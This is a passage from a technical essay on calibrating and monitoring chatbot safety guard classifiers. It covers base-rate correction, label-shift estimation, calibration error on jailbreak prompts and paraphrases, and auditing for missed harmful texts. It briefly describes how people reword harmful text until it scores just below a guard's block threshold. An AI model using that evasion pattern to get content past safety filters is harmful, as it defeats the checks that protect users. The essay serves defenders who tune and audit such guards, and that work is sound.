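For a cost ratio of 20, the block threshold is 0.048 on the corrected scale, or 0.83 on the uncorrected one. An operator who applied 0.048 to the uncorrected scores would block texts with a true harm probability as low as 0.0005, a cutoff that would be right for a cost ratio of 1,980.

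Base rates in the mixed prompt datasets that Liu and colleagues used range from 13 percent harmful in ToxicChat to 65 percent in Aegis. If a score of 0.5 is correct on XSTest, which is 44 percent harmful, the formula changes it to 0.15 at ToxicChat's base rate and 0.70 at Aegis's. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't make this adjustment, which may be one reason temperatures fitted on XSTest helped so little on other datasets.

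The formula assumes that harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) says that items in the old dataset must therefore have been chosen only by their labels, not by their content. Safety benchmarks often break this rule. XSTest's harmless prompts, for example, were chosen because they sound dangerous. If ordinary harmless texts reached a score of 0.9 only a fifth as often as the benchmark's harmless texts, the correct score in the example would be 0.31 instead of 0.083.

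### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled scores

Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate the new base rate without labels. The operator starts with the old base rate, corrects every score with the formula, and takes the average corrected score as the next estimate. Repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing gives the base rate under which the observed scores are most likely.

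Suppose a guard gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and both are well calibrated on a set of texts that is half harmful. In new traffic, 14 percent of texts score 0.9. The successive estimates of the harmful share are 21.2, 12.4, 9.2 and 7.6 percent, and they eventually settle at 5 percent. This is correct under the assumption, since 90 percent of harmful texts and 10 percent of harmless ones score 0.9, and 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14.

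The guard has to be recalibrated before either the estimate or the correction formula is used, because overconfidence makes both inaccurate. If training had tripled the log-odds, the two scores would be 0.9986 and 0.0014, and the estimate would settle at 13.9 percent, almost exactly the share of texts with the high score. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) repeats the warning that the method needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier. In the correction formula, if DPO has multiplied a guard's log-odds by 11, subtracting 4.6 from them is equivalent to subtracting only 0.42 from the true log-odds.

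*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) compares recalibration methods for adapting to a changed base rate. On image datasets, temperature scaling left average predictions that didn't match the true label shares, and methods with an added bias term gave better results. With two labels, the recommended method is Platt scaling. The paper also recommends using the average recalibrated score on the calibration set as the old base rate, because the procedure then returns the same base rate when nothing has changed. It proves that any local maximum of the likelihood is also the global maximum, so the starting value doesn't matter.

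In a simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on balanced data and tested it on sets with other base rates. Their estimate of the base rate averaged 21.4 percent when the true rate was 20 percent, and 14.7 percent when it was 10 percent. In the 10 percent case, correcting the scores with the estimated rate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94.0 percent achieved with the true rate.

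Estimating the base rate is harder for guard operators because harm is usually much rarer in their traffic. In the two-score example, suppose 1 percent of traffic is harmful and the share of harmless texts scoring 0.9 drifts from 10 to 11 percent. The estimated base rate becomes 2.2 percent, more than twice the true rate. A random sample of 1,500 labelled texts would give the base rate to within about half a percentage point without relying on the assumption. I would therefore use the unlabelled estimate only as a sign that the base rate may have changed, and use a labelled sample to measure it.

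### When harmless traffic changes

The clearest measurements of what happens when traffic differs from the calibration data come from detectors that look for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training) in the chatbot's internal signals. These detectors aren't guard models, but operators set their thresholds the same way. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5 percent false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, one detector's false-positive rate was 11.6 to 27.2 percent, depending on the chatbot. Calibrating on the same number of prompts from ToxicChat worked better, so the small sample wasn't the main cause of the increase.

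Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought the false-positive rate back down but greatly reduced recall. With Llama 2 as the chatbot, the false-positive rate fell from 23.6 to 5.4 percent, and average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. For one kind, recall was 11.4 percent at a false-positive rate of 5.4 percent and 100 percent at a rate of 7.6 percent. The scores for these prompts were bunched just below the threshold, so a small error in setting it could make the detector miss most of them.

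In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas set thresholds for a 1 percent false-positive rate and applied them unchanged to new data. ProtectAI-v2, a small classifier, wrongly flagged 39.7 percent of ordinary emails and tables. Its AUROC on that data was below 0.5, so no new threshold could have fixed the problem. A general-purpose model acting as judge ranked one set of attacks well, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80.5 percent of them at the original threshold. It flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless documents, so the operator could have lowered the threshold and stayed within the 1 percent limit.

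*CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guard's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar datasets, the best expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.6 percent, although the models were still good at ranking correct verdicts above incorrect ones.

### Jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar chatbots

Liu and colleagues tested guards on a set of 602 HarmBench items that includes jailbreak prompts and the replies to them. The next table compares the guards' ECE on this set and on HarmBench's plainly worded harmful requests.

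| Guard | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts | Replies to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |

The three guards that did best on plain requests did much worse on jailbreak prompts. All six had a lower ECE on the replies, perhaps because a jailbreak changes the prompt's wording more than the reply's. An operator who expects jailbreaks has good reason to check replies as well as prompts.

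WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 percent but an F1 of 92.8 percent, which Liu and colleagues cite as a warning that a classifier's confidence can be unreliable even when its verdicts are good. The two numbers are hard to reconcile. An F1 of 92.8 percent means that at most 13.4 percent of verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of texts, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. Underconfidence would have to account for at least 21.5 points, yet WildGuard's confidence on other prompts was mostly above 90 percent. Either its confidence was unusually low on these prompts, or the two measures were computed from different labels.

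Liu and colleagues also split the replies by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5 percent on replies from Llama 2 to 49.4 percent on replies from Solar, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 percent on Qwen to 37.3 percent on Koala. The researchers suggest that guards trained on one chatbot's replies transfer badly to others. Llama Guard was trained on replies from Llama models, which is consistent with its lowest ECE being on Llama 2. Base rates may also contribute to the differences, since some chatbots comply with jailbreaks more often than others.

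Each of the ten groups has only 33 to 69 replies, and small samples inflate ECE. WildGuard's ECE averaged 19.8 percent over the groups, compared with 13.1 percent on the whole set. The exact ranking of chatbots therefore means little, but Llama Guard's gap of 39 points is too large to be noise.

### Changes of wording

Even harmless rewording can change a classifier's score. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and then to paraphrase its answers. They scored the paraphrases with six guards: Llama Guard 3 at 1 and 8 billion parameters, Granite Guardian 3.1 at 2 and 8 billion, and ShieldGemma at 2 and 9 billion. Half of the answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard classified as unsafe with high confidence had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe, while only 0.25 percent of the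 answers it classified as safe with high confidence had a paraphrase that it classified as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The target came from the guard's own scores, so the training needed no labels. Using the average score as the target made the guards lean towards "safe" and lowered their accuracy, so they chose a more cautious one. It was the 25th percentile of the safety scores if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few looked much less safe, and the 40th otherwise.

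The share of answers with inconsistent verdicts fell by about 58 percent on average. Pinneri and Louizos also report that calibration error fell by up to 40 percent, but their detailed results are less impressive.

| Guard | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |
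| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |

The largest reduction in the table is 35 percent, and the average ECE fell only from 27.3 to 24.2 percent. The two guards that were already well calibrated got worse. These results make sense because the training never compares a guard's scores with labels, and a guard can be consistent but wrong.

Some of the measured inconsistency may be correct behavior, because the guard may be right to change its verdict when a paraphrase changes the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a model to check whether paraphrases kept their meaning. At the setting they adopted, its precision was 64 percent on a standard test of sentence similarity. A stricter confidence cutoff raises precision but discards most genuine paraphrases.

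People trying to get harmful text past a guard reword it and keep the versions that pass, which moves harmful texts to scores just below the threshold. Suppose 30 of 1,000 texts scoring about 0.03 are harmful. If rewording brings 40 more harmful texts to that score, the harmful share rises to 6.7 percent, and an operator with a threshold of 0.048 should now block the whole group. Once the operator does, people reword their texts again to reach a lower score. The frequency of harm at a given score therefore depends partly on where the threshold is, so no calibration map fitted to past traffic stays accurate for long.

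### Whether preference-tuned guards suffer more

When preference tuning stretches a guard's log-odds, a small change in the evidence causes a large change in its score. But recalibration undoes the stretching, so stretching alone doesn't make a recalibrated guard more fragile than one trained with SFT.

The closest evidence is Yaldiz and colleagues' comparison on moderation prompts. Moving from the dataset that supplied the training examples to XSTest raised ECE by 4.8 percentage points for the SFT models and 4.0 points for the GRPO models, so the change didn't hurt calibration more for GRPO than for SFT. This single comparison covers only one change of dataset and doesn't include DPO.

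Results for general question answering don't settle the matter. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports an average calibration error of 8.5 percent for models tuned with DPO or RLHF when the questions come from a new dataset, against 6.7 percent for its own method. Xiao and colleagues report a much larger difference for Olmo 2 on unfamiliar questions, with a classwise ECE of 0.6635 after DPO and 0.0637 after their fine-tuning. The 0.6635 is hard to reconcile with the same model's ordinary ECE of 13.3 percent on school science questions, and it may have a misplaced decimal point.

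SFT also has problems on unfamiliar data, which *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) attributes to fine-tuning making a model's internal representations less varied. WildGuard, a supervised guard, was among the strongest classifiers on Lek and colleagues' held-out benchmarks, but its confidence was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's. In *GSPR* (2025), a guard trained with SFT alone classified examples from unfamiliar datasets poorly, while versions trained with PPO or GRPO did much better. That experiment did not measure the reliability of the guards' probabilities.

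The choice of training data may matter more than the objective. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports that long SFT made its guard flag too many harmless texts. When the harmless examples for reinforcement learning resembled those from SFT, the guard earned nearly perfect rewards in training but got worse on harmless test texts. The paper therefore required the harmless examples for reinforcement learning to come from datasets that the SFT stage hadn't used.

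### Auditing traffic

An operator who reviews only blocked texts can measure how many blocks are wrong, but not how many harmful texts the guard misses. Suppose a guard receives a million texts a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. It blocks 20,000 texts, including 7,000 of the harmful ones. Reviewers correctly find that 35 percent of the blocked texts are harmful. But if the operator assumes that those 7,000 are all the harmful texts in the traffic, it will estimate a base rate of 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent, and recall of 100 percent instead of 70 percent.

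The 3,000 missed texts are spread among 980,000 allowed texts. A random audit of 1,000 allowed texts would find about three missed texts, which is consistent with 600 to 8,600 misses a day. An audit of 5,000 would narrow the range to roughly 1,500 to 4,500.

Concentrating the audit just below the threshold, where harm is more common, is the right way to check the threshold itself, but it can be a poor way to count misses. Suppose 750 of the missed texts are among 30,000 that score between 0.01 and 0.048, and the other 2,250 are among 950,000 with lower scores. To count misses most precisely with 5,000 labels, the operator should use only about 450 of them on the higher-scoring group. An operator who wants to check the threshold and count misses needs two samples.

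Audits also need to cover the lowest scores because some guards give those scores to attacks they miss. In *Confidently Wrong*, the attacks that detectors missed had average scores of 0.01 or less. Low scores were partly inevitable, since a missed attack had to score below the frozen thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. Still, an audit that only checked scores from the threshold down to half of it could have overlooked many of these attacks.

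User complaints are a useful warning but a biased sample, because people complain about wrongful blocks far more readily than about harmful answers they asked for.

### When to refit

Score distributions are easy to monitor, and Saerens and colleagues give a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed. In their simulation, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms in ten runs where the base rate stayed the same. With millions of texts, though, it will also detect changes too small to matter. If the base rate rises from 1 to 1.2 percent, a threshold set for a cost ratio of 20 will instead suit a ratio of about 17, a difference well within most operators' uncertainty about their costs. If the base rate rises to 2 percent, the threshold will suit a ratio of 10, and the operator should correct the scores.

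Labelled audits give a more direct test. If the recalibrated scores of 2,000 audited texts near the threshold add up to 100, the operator should expect about 100 harmful texts, give or take 20. A count of 108 is within that range, but a count of 150 means the operator needs a new recalibration map. If the ratio of actual to expected harmful texts is similar at every score, refitting the intercept is enough. If the ratio varies with the score, the operator has to refit the slope as well.

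*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from the new data recovered most of the lost calibration. Fifty is too few when harm is rare, because if 1 percent of traffic is harmful, a random sample of 50 texts has a 61 percent chance of containing no harmful text.

Some changes call for new checks even before an audit finds a problem.

| Change | What to recheck |
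|---|---|
| New guard version, prompt format or numerical precision | The maps and thresholds for both prompts and replies |
| New policy wording | The old labels first, then the base rate, maps and thresholds |
| New chatbot behind the guard | The map and threshold for replies |
| New language, product or group of users | The share of harmful texts near the threshold within the new traffic |

After a policy change, reviewers have to relabel old texts where the definition of harm has changed, because a calibration map fitted to the old labels would reproduce the old policy. When only the guard version changes, the old labels remain valid, and the operator can score the same texts with the new guard and refit the map at once. If those texts are too old to represent current traffic, the operator can, as a stopgap, run both guards on recent traffic and set the new guard's threshold so that it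 blocks the same share of texts as the old one. This keeps the number of blocks steady while reviewers label a fresh sample, but the new guard may block different texts, so its miss rate is unknown until the labeling is finished.
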